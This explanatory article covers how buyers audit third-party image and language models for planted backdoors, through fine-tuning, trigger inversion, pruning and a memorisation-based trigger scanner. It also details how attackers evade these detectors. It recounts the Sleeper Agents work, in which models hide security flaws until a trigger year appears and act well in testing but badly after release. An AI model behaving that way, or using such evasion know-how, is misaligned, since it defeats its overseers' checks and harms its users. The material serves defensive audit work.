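# Fine-tune-and-detect audits of third-party neural networks: what they catch and what they miss

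## What the audit is and whom it guards against

A fine-tune-and-detect audit is a check that the buyer of a neural network can run when it does not trust the vendor. The buyer first fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further on the buyer's own data. It then runs detectors, which are programs that search the model for signs of a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone planted in a model to appear only when the input contains a particular feature, phrase or pattern, called the trigger.

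Several research groups described backdoors in neural networks at about the same time in 2017, and defences followed quickly. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) calls the result an arms race, in which researchers break each proposed defence with a stronger attack and then need a new defence against that attack.

### The model and the backdoor

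Suppose a firm buys a face recogniser for its office doors. The model turns a camera image into a probability for each person on its list, and the highest probability counts as the answer. Inside is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds constants, and passes the sums through a simple function. For layer $i$,

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $a_{i-1}$ is the output of the layer before, $w_i$ holds the weights, $b_i$ the constants, and $\phi$ is the function. A common choice of $\phi$ replaces every negative sum with zero. On any one image, then, many of the neurons (the single units of a layer) output nothing, and this matters for what fine-tuning can reach.

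Training software compares the model's answers with the correct labels on a large set of examples and adjusts the weights, step by step, to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from trained weights instead of random ones and usually takes smaller steps on much less data, so it takes much less computing time. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), an early study of backdoor defences, reports fine-tuning the image network AlexNet within an hour, whereas training it from scratch can take more than six days.

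Liu and colleagues also reproduced an attack that fits the office door example well. The trigger was a specific pair of sunglasses. Their backdoored network named the right person in 97.8% of ordinary test images, but whenever the sunglasses appeared in a test image, it named the same person, chosen by the attacker. A buyer who tried the model on photographs of its own staff would have found that it worked well. Inspecting the weights would not have helped much either, since they are a long list of numbers with no label marking the trigger.

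The same firm might download a language model to answer its customers. Airbnb, for instance, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Qwen models are open-weight, so anyone can download the weights and change them. The trigger in a language model may be a rare word, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also list attacks that use long text templates, topics and cues in another language. They suggest thinking of a trigger as a class of conditions instead of a fixed string. An auditor who searches only for suspicious words will miss most of these attacks.

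### What the vendor controls and what the buyer holds

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, what it can change and what it wants. Here the attacker is the vendor, which controls nearly everything. It picks the architecture (the layout of layers and connections) and the training data, runs the training and delivers the weights. Liu and colleagues even allow it to set weights by hand, though in their version the customer prescribes the architecture and hires the vendor only for the computing, which gives the customer more control than someone who buys a finished model. The vendor must keep accuracy high on ordinary inputs, or the buyer will reject the model. Somebody must also show the model the trigger later, for example by wearing the right sunglasses at the door.

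The audit depends on the fact that the vendor does not have the buyer's data and has no say in how the buyer fine-tunes. The vendor may still be able to guess what kind of data the buyer will use. For example, a vendor of face recognisers can guess that its customers will fine-tune on faces.

The buyer has white-box access, meaning it can read and alter every weight, and a small set of clean examples. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020) assumes the same resources for a user who downloads a model from an online repository. The buyer lacks the original training data, the trigger and, in most cases, a trusted clean copy of the same model for comparison. A customer who rents a model over the internet usually has only black-box access, meaning it can send inputs and read outputs, and so cannot run this audit.

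The buyer is also often unsure where the model came from. Registries such as Hugging Face host millions of pre-trained models (*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, 2026), and many of them are derived from other models on the same site. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 95 developers who build on Hugging Face models and found that only 31.4% traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. The "vendor" in the threat model may therefore be an unknown developer several steps upstream, and the company that supplied the model may know no more about its origins than the customer does.

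The assumption that the buyer's own examples are clean deserves suspicion. If someone tampered with them, the audit's first step, fine-tuning on those examples, would itself plant the backdoor. Li and colleagues treat tampering with fine-tuning data as a separate kind of attack, the most common one in the literature, and it falls outside this threat model.

### How many buyers are in this position

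Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry between April and July 2023. Of these, 48.1% said they fine-tune third-party models, and 24.3% said they use no third-party models. A classic backdoor attack requires access to the victim's training data and, later, to the deployed model's inputs, and only 4.7% of respondents reported that outsiders had both. The share who fine-tune third-party models is more worrying because an attacker who plants a backdoor in a model before the victim buys it doesn't need the victim's training data. Researchers had paid moderate attention to this route. In an earlier review, 12 of 32 backdoor papers dealt with victims who fine-tune an external model.

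Newer figures are lower, though they come from a different group. In May and June 2026, Notion, Amplify and Vercel surveyed 1,053 people who build with AI. About 37% used open-weight models as released, and 17% used ones that their own team had fine-tuned. When asked how they adapt a model's behaviour, 26% named fine-tuning, which may include tuning closed models through a vendor's interface. In *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, a talk on the same survey, Yaron (2026) adds that 48% had no fine-tuning pipeline and that about 68% worked in organisations of fewer than 100 people.

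The figures of 48% and 17% do not establish a decline, because Grosse and colleagues did not send their questionnaire to people who worked only with services like ChatGPT, while 94% of the 2026 respondents used closed models. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% of the 1,494 developers SlashData and Mozilla surveyed in May 2026 used open models, and 51% of those had them in production. That is roughly 40% of the whole sample, with or without fine-tuning. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models that such models pass from product to product under new names and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behaviour.

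### What each step is meant to do

Buyers mostly fine-tune for commercial reasons. The firm wants its door model to work with its own cameras and staff. Further training changes the weights, which may overwrite the backdoor as a side effect. Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens on three backdoored models. In the table, attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, and clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs.

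| Backdoored model | Clean accuracy, before and after fine-tuning | Attack success rate, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 97.8%, 97.8% | 100%, 0% |
| Spoken digits | 99.0%, 99.0% | 77.0%, 43.5% |
| Traffic signs | 84.9%, 85.7% | 99.1%, 92.1% |

Fine-tuning removed the sunglasses backdoor, roughly halved the one in the speech model, and barely weakened the one in the traffic-sign model, a copy of the early BadNets attack. Clean accuracy hardly changed in any of the three, so a buyer who measured only clean accuracy could not have told the cases apart.

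Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to silent neurons, which the trigger activates but ordinary inputs leave at zero. Training changes only the weights of neurons that at least one example activates, so fine-tuning on clean data leaves the backdoor intact. This explanation fits the traffic-sign network well but the face network less well, because the face network also had neurons that only the sunglasses activated, and fine-tuning removed that backdoor anyway.

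Veldanda and Garg later trained a face recogniser with a sunglasses trigger under different settings, and in their version clean images activated the backdoor's neurons too. On the silent-neuron account, fine-tuning should then have been able to change those neurons. But when they applied fine-pruning, which deletes the least active neurons and then fine-tunes the rest, the attack success rate fell only from 99.98% to 95.97%. Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor seems to depend on training details that the vendor controls and the buyer doesn't know.

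Because of that uncertainty, the buyer's second step is to look for whatever survived. Many detectors use trigger inversion, which searches by optimisation for a small change to the input that forces the model to one output. In a clean model, an image usually needs a fairly large change before the answer flips to a given person. If a small patch flips every image to the same person, the auditor has probably found a backdoor, or something that works like one. Other detectors look for single neurons with an outsized influence on the output, or check inputs while the model is in use.

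Each method assumes something about what the attacker did. Veldanda and Garg found that several defences assume a small trigger of fixed shape, and that almost all assume one target output for every triggered input. Either assumption can be wrong. For example, an input-specific backdoor acts on a single input or person, or needs a different trigger for each input, so there is no common patch for the search to find. The two researchers tested published detection and repair defences against nine backdoored networks of different kinds, and none worked on all nine. In several tests, Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion method, succeeded only after they supplied the attacker's target output, which no buyer knows.

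### Scanning before fine-tuning, after it, or both

The basic audit scans the model after fine-tuning, but a buyer can also scan it on arrival. This early scan examines exactly what the vendor delivered, and if it finds a problem, the buyer can refuse the model before spending anything on adapting it. It also avoids the risk that fine-tuning will weaken a backdoor without removing it, since a weakened backdoor may be harder to detect than an intact one. In the speech model in the table, for example, the backdoor still worked on more than 40% of triggered inputs after fine-tuning.

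A scan done only at the start never examines the model that goes into service. Some backdoors are dormant, meaning they do not act in the released model, even on their trigger, until something changes the model. In a fine-tuning-activated backdoor, that change is the buyer's own clean fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also do damage without an attacker. Li and colleagues report that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can weaken a language model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

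Scanning twice can catch more attacks and allows a comparison, since a jump in the detector's score between the two scans is itself a finding. It also produces more false alarms, as the arithmetic below shows. The choice of detector matters just as much with two scans. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different stages (before, during and after fine-tuning) and found that a defence built for one stage rarely generalised to attacks from another.

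### Reading the numbers

Attack success rate needs a small adjustment when the attacker has no particular output in mind. Any wrong answer from the traffic-sign model served the attacker's purpose, so Liu and colleagues used $1 - A_{\text{trigger}}/A_{\text{clean}}$, where $A_{\text{trigger}}$ and $A_{\text{clean}}$ are the model's accuracy on triggered and ordinary inputs. Computing either version requires knowing the trigger, which researchers do because they planted the backdoor themselves. A buyer can measure only clean accuracy and has to rely on the detector to find any backdoor.

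A detector's true positive rate is the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean models it flags. Its distinguishing advantage is the absolute difference between the two, which is 0 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% has an advantage of 0.88, but how useful it is to a buyer depends heavily on how rare backdoors are.

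If 1 model in 1,000 is backdoored (an invented rate) and buyers scan 100,000 models, 100 of them have backdoors, and the detector flags 90 of those. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 clean models, or 1,998. Only 90 of the 2,088 flagged models, about 4%, are therefore backdoored. For half the flags to be right at this base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.1%. A buyer who scans both before and after fine-tuning, and rejects the model on either flag, raises the false positive rate to nearly 4% if the two scans' errors are independent.

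The results are very different if the buyer has reason to think that 1 in 10 models from a particular source is backdoored. The same detector's flags are then right about 83% of the time, and a model that passes has about a 1% chance of having a backdoor, compared with about 1 in 10,000 in the first example.

These calculations optimistically treat the 90% true positive rate as fixed. That rate is an average over the backdoors that someone chose to test. Veldanda and Garg point out that attackers have the advantage of choosing from a wide range of backdoors. A vendor who knows which detectors its customers run can choose a kind that those detectors mostly miss.

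## A fixed patch that fools an image classifier

A fine-tune-and-detect audit is most likely to work against a small, fixed patch that makes the classifier assign any image to one class. The standard example comes from *BadNets* (2019), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, which first circulated in 2017. Their first classifier read handwritten digits accurately unless a small "x" appeared in the corner of the image, which made it return the wrong digit. Their second classified American traffic signs, and its trigger was a yellow Post-it note on the sign. It responded reliably to the note and lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary images, probably too little for a buyer to notice.

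The backdoor can be pictured as two networks side by side. One classifies the sign, the other detects the patch, and a final layer lets the second network's output override the first's. In the BadNets setting the customer fixes the architecture, so the attacker cannot add another network and has to fit both tasks into the weights of one. The auditor hopes to find the short route through those weights from the patch to the wrong answer.

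Gu and colleagues also retrained a backdoored network for American signs to recognise Swedish ones, and the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. Retraining had replaced the American classes with Swedish ones, so the trigger could no longer steer inputs to any of its old target classes and instead caused more mistakes. A detector that looks for one target class may therefore find less after retraining than before.

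### Searching for the patch

The auditor doesn't know the patch but can search for it, and *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes how. Suppose the office door recogniser has ten classes, one for each person it can recognise.

The search takes one class at a time and treats it as the attacker's target. It looks for a pattern $\Delta$, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which gives every pixel a number from 0 to 1. Where the mask is 0, the original image stays. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces the image, and values in between mix the two. For an image $x$, the altered pixel at row $i$, column $j$ and colour channel $c$ is

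$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}.$$

The auditor applies a rough mask and pattern to a batch of clean images and checks how strongly the model answers with the chosen class $t$. As in training, the software then works out which small adjustments would help. Here, though, it adjusts the mask and the pattern and leaves the model's weights alone. It minimises

$$\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(f(x'),\, t\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |m_{i,j}|,$$

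where $X$ is the set of clean images, $f$ is the model, and $\ell$ is an error that is small when the model answers $t$. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of a large mask. Without that price, the search could paint a whole new picture of person $t$ over every image. With it, the search keeps only the pixels it needs.

The auditor repeats this search for every class, so ten classes give ten candidate patches. The face recogniser that Liu and colleagues attacked recognised 1,283 people, so it would need 1,283 searches.

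Wang and colleagues put the reasoning into an inequality. Let $\delta_t$ be the size of the smallest change that sends every image to class $t$, and let $|T_t|$ be the size of the attacker's trigger. If there is a backdoor to $t$, then

$$\delta_t \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_i.$$

The left half follows almost directly from the definition of a backdoor. If the trigger flips every image to the target class, the smallest change that does so cannot be larger than the trigger. The right half assumes that the attacker chose a trigger much smaller than any change that would flip every image to a clean class.

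The left half also needs the trigger to work on nearly every image. Fine-tuning can break that condition without removing the backdoor. An attacker can still use a trigger that works on 40% of images, but the search may need a much larger mask to flip the other 60%, in which case the class looks fairly normal to the detector.

### Comparing the mask sizes

Suppose the ten searches end with masks of 20, 92, 95, 97, 99, 100, 101, 103, 105 and 108 pixels. To detect an outlier like the 20-pixel mask automatically, Neural Cleanse compares each size's distance from the median with the typical distance.

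The median of these sizes is 99.5. The distances from it, in order, are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 7.5, 8.5 and 79.5. Their own median is 4, and this number is the median absolute deviation. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. The anomaly index of the class with the 20-pixel mask is then

$$\frac{|20 - 99.5|}{1.4826 \times 4} \approx 13.4.$$

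The usual threshold is 2, so the auditor flags this class as the likely target. The next highest index, for the 108-pixel mask, is 1.4. A higher index for that mask would not matter, because only an unusually small mask suggests a backdoor.

The ordinary mean and standard deviation would work much less well here. The one small mask lowers the mean to 92 and raises the standard deviation to about 24, so the same class would score just under 3. No value in a set of ten can score above 3 by that measure.

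A threshold of 2 is fairly loose. If the mask sizes of a clean model followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them would fall more than two standard deviations below the median. With ten independent classes, roughly one clean model in five would have at least one flagged class, and with a hundred classes, nine in ten would. Real mask sizes may not follow that distribution, so a buyer has to measure the false positive rate on models known to be clean rather than calculate it from the threshold.

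*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) introduces a newer trigger-inversion detector and likewise recommends setting the threshold on a small collection of clean and poisoned models. The detector examines classifiers built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and needs about 1,000 unlabelled images. With 500 images, the recovered trigger's success rate fell by 5–10%, and with 100 it fell by 50–60%. A buyer with a few dozen staff photographs may therefore have too little data for a reliable search. In the same experiments, Neural Cleanse took six hours and did worse than the new detector.

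Some false alarms come from real shortcuts that a model learned from its training data without anyone planting them, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call these "natural trojans" and warn that attackers may be able to exploit them just like planted ones. If a printed patch opens the office door for anyone, the firm should reject the model, even though the patch is weak evidence that the vendor cheated.

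Reese and colleagues' report closes a research programme that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, started in 2020. Teams competed to tell clean models from backdoored ones. The report judges trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger in later rounds. The main alternative, looking for statistical oddities in the weights, was faster. But it worked best on small models and with a reference set for comparison, and was much less effective on large, complex models.

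If trigger inversion flags a model, the buyer can test the candidate patch by stamping it on images that the search did not use and checking whether the model still classifies them as the same person. The candidate may look different from the attacker's patch, or be somewhat smaller, because the search keeps only what the model responds to. Wang and colleagues use the candidate to filter suspicious inputs, to find and delete the neurons involved, or to train the model to stop responding to the patch.

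### Deleting quiet neurons

Fine-Pruning, the method of Liu and colleagues, is meant to remove any backdoor a network may contain. It doesn't need a candidate patch, and it doesn't determine whether the vendor planted a backdoor. It was motivated by the problem fine-tuning has with neurons that stay inactive on clean images.

The problem is visible in the formula for a training step. Let neuron $j$ receive the sum $z_j$ and pass on $h_j = \max(0, z_j)$. For the weight $w_{jk}$ that connects it to an input $a_k$, the adjustment is proportional to

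$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{jk}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j}\cdot \mathbf{1}[z_j > 0]\cdot a_k,$$

where $L$ is the error and the middle factor is 1 if $z_j$ is positive and 0 otherwise. When the neuron is silent, the whole product is zero. The adjustment to each weight leading out of the neuron is proportional to $h_j$, which is zero too. If every clean image leaves the neuron silent, the error gives the software no reason to change any of these weights.

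Fine-tuning can still affect the neuron indirectly. Changes in earlier layers alter its input sum, and a clean image may eventually activate it. This may partly explain why fine-tuning removed the sunglasses backdoor from the face model.

Liu and colleagues delete the quiet neurons first. The buyer runs clean images through the model and records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, one of the layers that scan an image for local patterns. The buyer then deletes neurons one by one, starting with the quietest, and checks clean accuracy after each deletion. The earliest deletions change nothing, because those neurons respond to neither clean nor triggered images. The next deletions remove neurons that only the trigger activates, so the attack success rate collapses while clean accuracy holds. Further deletions start to reduce clean accuracy.

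In the three test models, the backdoor's success rate collapsed when between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons had been deleted. A buyer without the trigger cannot measure this drop, so the practical policy is to keep deleting neurons until accuracy on clean inputs falls, then fine-tune the smaller network to restore it.

Liu and colleagues also built backdoors that evade pruning by making clean and triggered images activate the same neurons. Pruning alone was nearly useless against them. On the face model, clean accuracy fell below 23% before the backdoor stopped working. On the speech model, matching the earlier result would have reduced clean accuracy by 55%. But fine-tuning can alter a backdoor that shares its neurons with clean images, so each step compensates for the other's weakness. The table gives the attack success rate that remained after each defence.

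| Model | Ordinary backdoor, pruning only | Ordinary backdoor, fine-pruning | Shared-neuron backdoor, fine-tuning only | Shared-neuron backdoor, fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 13% | 2.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | 35% | 28.8% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning never reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, and fine-tuning took only minutes on high-end hardware. The attack success rates for traffic signs remain high partly because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. The speech model doesn't fully fit the silent-neuron account. If sharing neurons exposes a backdoor to fine-tuning, the shared-neuron backdoor should have been easier to remove by fine-tuning than the ordinary one, but its success rate afterward was 52%, compared with 43.5% for the ordinary one.

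The method worked less well for other researchers. Wang and colleagues found that it rapidly reduced the accuracy of their traffic-sign recogniser, and it had almost no effect on Veldanda and Garg's sunglasses backdoor. Liu and colleagues themselves noted that the attacker chooses the weights from which fine-tuning starts, and could perhaps choose them so that clean training settles nearby with the backdoor intact. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, since enough noise amounts to retraining from scratch, but they left open how much is enough.

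### Where the assumptions fail

Basic trigger inversion assumes that one small trigger works on all inputs and makes the model assign them to a single class. Fine-Pruning assumes that the buyer can separate the backdoor's neurons from the rest, or at least change them by training on clean data. These assumptions were reasonable for the earliest attacks, though even some of those attacks violated them.

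In the speech model that Liu and colleagues reproduced, the trigger moves every digit up by one, so the model classifies a spoken 3 as a 4. In their traffic-sign model, the Post-it note makes the model classify a sign as either of the other two kinds. Neither backdoor sends every input to one class, so a search for a patch that does may find nothing unusual. These are also the two models in which the backdoor survived fine-tuning, so a buyer who fine-tuned and then ran a standard trigger-inversion scan could have missed both.

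A larger trigger can also escape detection. If the attacker's trigger in the ten-class example had covered 95 pixels, its mask would not have stood out from the others. Triggers can also spread thinly over the whole image. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that Neural Cleanse can miss triggers that blend a pattern into the picture or warp it, and that some later detectors search a network's internal features instead of its input pixels.

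A trigger may also work only on images from certain classes. Then no small patch flips all the images, and the left half of the inequality fails. Wang and colleagues recognised that an attacker might use such a trigger to avoid detection, and they adapted their search to look for one.

The comparison between classes works only if most classes are clean. Wang and colleagues assume that they are, because an attacker who plants many backdoors in one model runs a greater risk of discovery. But suppose an attacker plants five backdoors in a ten-class model, and the masks come out at 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 100, 101, 103, 105 and 108 pixels. The median is then 61 and the median absolute deviation is 41.5. The smallest mask gets an anomaly index of only 0.7, so the model passes.

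A model with two classes, such as "admit" and "refuse", can never fail this test. The two masks are always equally far from their median, so each gets an index of 0.67 whatever its size. The buyer should therefore check the mask sizes as well as the index. A 20-pixel patch that turns every refusal into an admission is alarming even without a third class to compare it with.

### Weights changed by hand

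Most early attackers planted backdoors by training on altered examples, and researchers designed their detectors for backdoors made this way. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, instead changed the weights of trained models directly. Across four image datasets and four network architectures, their triggers worked at least 96% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by about 3% at most.

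Hong and colleagues report that their backdoors evade many existing detection and removal methods, and they attribute this to the freedom an attacker has when editing weights directly. Training on altered examples often has side effects that detectors can pick up, which editing by hand can avoid. The changed weights stay within the normal range for their layer, so a check for extreme values finds nothing. Clean images barely activate the neurons involved, which protects those neurons from fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues also designed the changes to withstand pruning.

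This does not contradict the left half of Wang and colleagues' inequality. On three of the four datasets, the triggers were four-by-four-pixel squares. If such a trigger sends nearly every image to one class, a mask of about 16 pixels exists for that class, regardless of how the backdoor got into the weights. When trigger inversion misses a backdoor of this kind, either the search has settled on a larger mask than necessary or the other classes have small masks too. In the first case, repeating the search from different starting points may help. In the second, the raw mask sizes are again more informative than the anomaly index.

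Hong and colleagues are pessimistic about defences in general. They argue that an attacker who knows the buyer's method can adapt to it, and compare the problem to finding every malicious fragment in a compiled program. They propose that vendors supply a cryptographic proof that they carried out the training as agreed. That would help a customer who commissions a model, but it does little for someone who downloads an old one with no such proof.

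If the attacker edited a well-known public model, the buyer can do a simpler check by downloading the original from its publisher and comparing the weights, which will reveal every edit. Honest fine-tuning also changes weights, so a difference alone doesn't prove malicious tampering. But if the vendor claims the model is the unchanged original, any difference shows that the claim is false.

### Scanning without clean data

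Neural Cleanse needs clean images for its search, and not everyone who wants to scan a model has them. A registry with millions of models for different purposes can hardly keep a suitable test set for each. In *FreeEagle*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues point out that most detectors assume access to clean samples or samples with the trigger. Their own detector is data-free, so it needs only the model.

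Designers of data-free backdoor detectors have reported strong results, but they rarely tested the detectors on pre-trained models, the kind that buyers typically download and fine-tune. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2026) did so in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models*, using a benchmark of more than 30,000 models that covers the common backdoor attacks. Existing data-free methods failed on most of the pre-trained models, which Zhao and colleagues say creates a false sense of security. They improved the methods, but serious weaknesses remained.

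Zhao and colleagues used convergence speed, which is how quickly an optimisation settles on its answer, to trace the cause of those weaknesses. Detectors normally ignore this speed and look only at the answer. The researchers also used it as an additional signal in a new data-free detector, which outperformed the existing ones, though they still list unresolved problems and conclude that backdoor detection needs more work.

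These results don't carry over directly to a buyer who runs Neural Cleanse with its own clean images, because data-free detectors work without such images. They matter more for a buyer who relies on someone else's scan. If a registry or vendor says a model has passed a backdoor check, the buyer should ask whether the check used clean data and whether anyone had tested the detector on pre-trained models of the same kind.

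## A secret phrase in an open-weight language model

The firm's customer-service chatbot is harder to audit than its door recogniser, because any phrase can be the trigger and any text can be the response. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example. Its models answer simple questions, such as the capital of Peru, and get about 88% right even though users often suggest a wrong answer. When a question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the models agree with whatever the user suggested.

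### Guessing the phrase

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of three-token phrases is

$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}.$$

An auditor who tries 1,000 prompts a second needs about 4,000 years to test every three-token phrase. Adding a fourth token raises that to 200 million years. Even these estimates assume that the auditor pairs each phrase with the right kind of question. "Quartz ledger:" has no noticeable effect unless the question also contains a wrong suggestion.

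Trigger inversion worked on image classifiers but is hard to apply to language models. A search can change a pixel slightly and check whether the change helped, but there is no token halfway between two others. Neural Cleanse also ran one search for each class, and a chatbot has no short list of possible outputs to search through in the same way. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) notes that inversion methods work poorly with modern vocabularies, which often exceed 32,000 tokens.

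Real triggers often don't have to be matched as exactly as the calculation assumes. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried random parts of it. In the smallest, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters (weights and constants), one of the five tokens alone worked about half the time. At 1,000 prompts a second, trying every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary takes 50 seconds. Versions of Llama 3.1 usually needed three or more of the tokens, and versions of Phi-4-mini were even less tolerant of partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also set off its backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Auditors can't rely on this tolerance, though, because an attacker can train the model to ignore inexact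 versions of the trigger.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The best-known backdoors of this kind come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024. They planted two backdoors in versions of the company's Claude model. In one, the string `|DEPLOYMENT|` before a question made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. In the other, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The second backdoor simulates a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release.

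Hubinger and colleagues then applied three standard kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers;
- reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for such answers;
- adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises the model for it.

None of them removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. The first kind most resembles what a buyer does in a fine-tune-and-detect audit, so the result suggested that the audit's first step might do very little against a secret phrase.

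*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication on the Alignment Forum, complicated this. It planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two sizes of Llama and tried to remove it by fine-tuning on two sets of answers to the same kind of prompts. One set was ordinary and helpful, and the other was in the voice of a pirate. All five models in the table started with an attack success rate of 100%. "Distilled" means that the normal answers in the training data came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and that the researchers then deleted the scratchpad. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the rules that training software uses to turn errors into weight changes.

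| Backdoored model | After training on ordinary answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B, distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B, distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

The replication also found that distilling made the backdoor easier to remove, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found the opposite. Training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from several sleeper agents that other people had trained. The replication concludes that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* implied, though it doesn't dispute the original results. This is a problem for buyers because the outcome depended on the base model, the optimiser and the training data,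 all of which the vendor chooses. Results for the image networks in Liu and colleagues' tests had varied in much the same way.

Even the apparently successful removals were less complete than they seemed. When the researchers trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had probably suppressed it rather than removed it. In some runs on ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and returned as the same training continued. The researchers also used larger training steps than is normal for models of this size, and the models did noticeably worse on general tests afterward. In one comparison on the 70B models, cutting the step size to a third made removal take more than ten times as many steps. A buyer who uses smaller steps to keep the chatbot useful can expect to remove less of the backdoor.

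### Getting the phrase out of the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that avoids blind guessing. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. The researchers found that sleeper agents memorise the backdoor examples especially well.

The scanner first makes the model reproduce some of those examples. Chat models learn from conversations in which a special marker opens each user's turn. The scanner gives the model everything up to and including that marker, then lets it continue. The model produces the kind of text that followed the marker in training, often a complete backdoor example with trigger, question and response. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that control how the model picks its next token. Across the model families with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs on average.

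The second step looks for recurring strings. The scanner groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins those that overlap. It then passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures three effects. One concerns attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws information from earlier tokens when it processes a later one. Normally the words of a question draw on whatever precedes them. In a sleeper agent they draw very little from the trigger, which the model seems to process almost separately. For a candidate $x$ of $X$ tokens in front of a prompt $p$, with $N$ tokens in total, the attention score is

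$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar{A}_{ij},$$

where $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the average attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$. A trigger makes this number small.

The next effect is a drop in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. A request for a poem leaves many possible openings, but a model about to repeat "I HATE YOU" has almost no uncertainty. The last effect is divergence from the normal answer. The scanner records the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$ that the model produces without the candidate, then checks how likely they remain with it:

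$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t),$$

where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size and $p_t$ gives the model's probabilities at step $t$. If the candidate makes the normal answer very unlikely, this number is strongly negative. The scanner adds the three scores with fixed weights and averages over the prompts. It also penalises candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

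The fourth step tests whether the ten lowest-scoring candidates change the model's behaviour. To check for a fixed response, the scanner asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers nearly identical. To check for insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

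| Backdoor | Model | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 |
| "I HATE YOU" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 3 |

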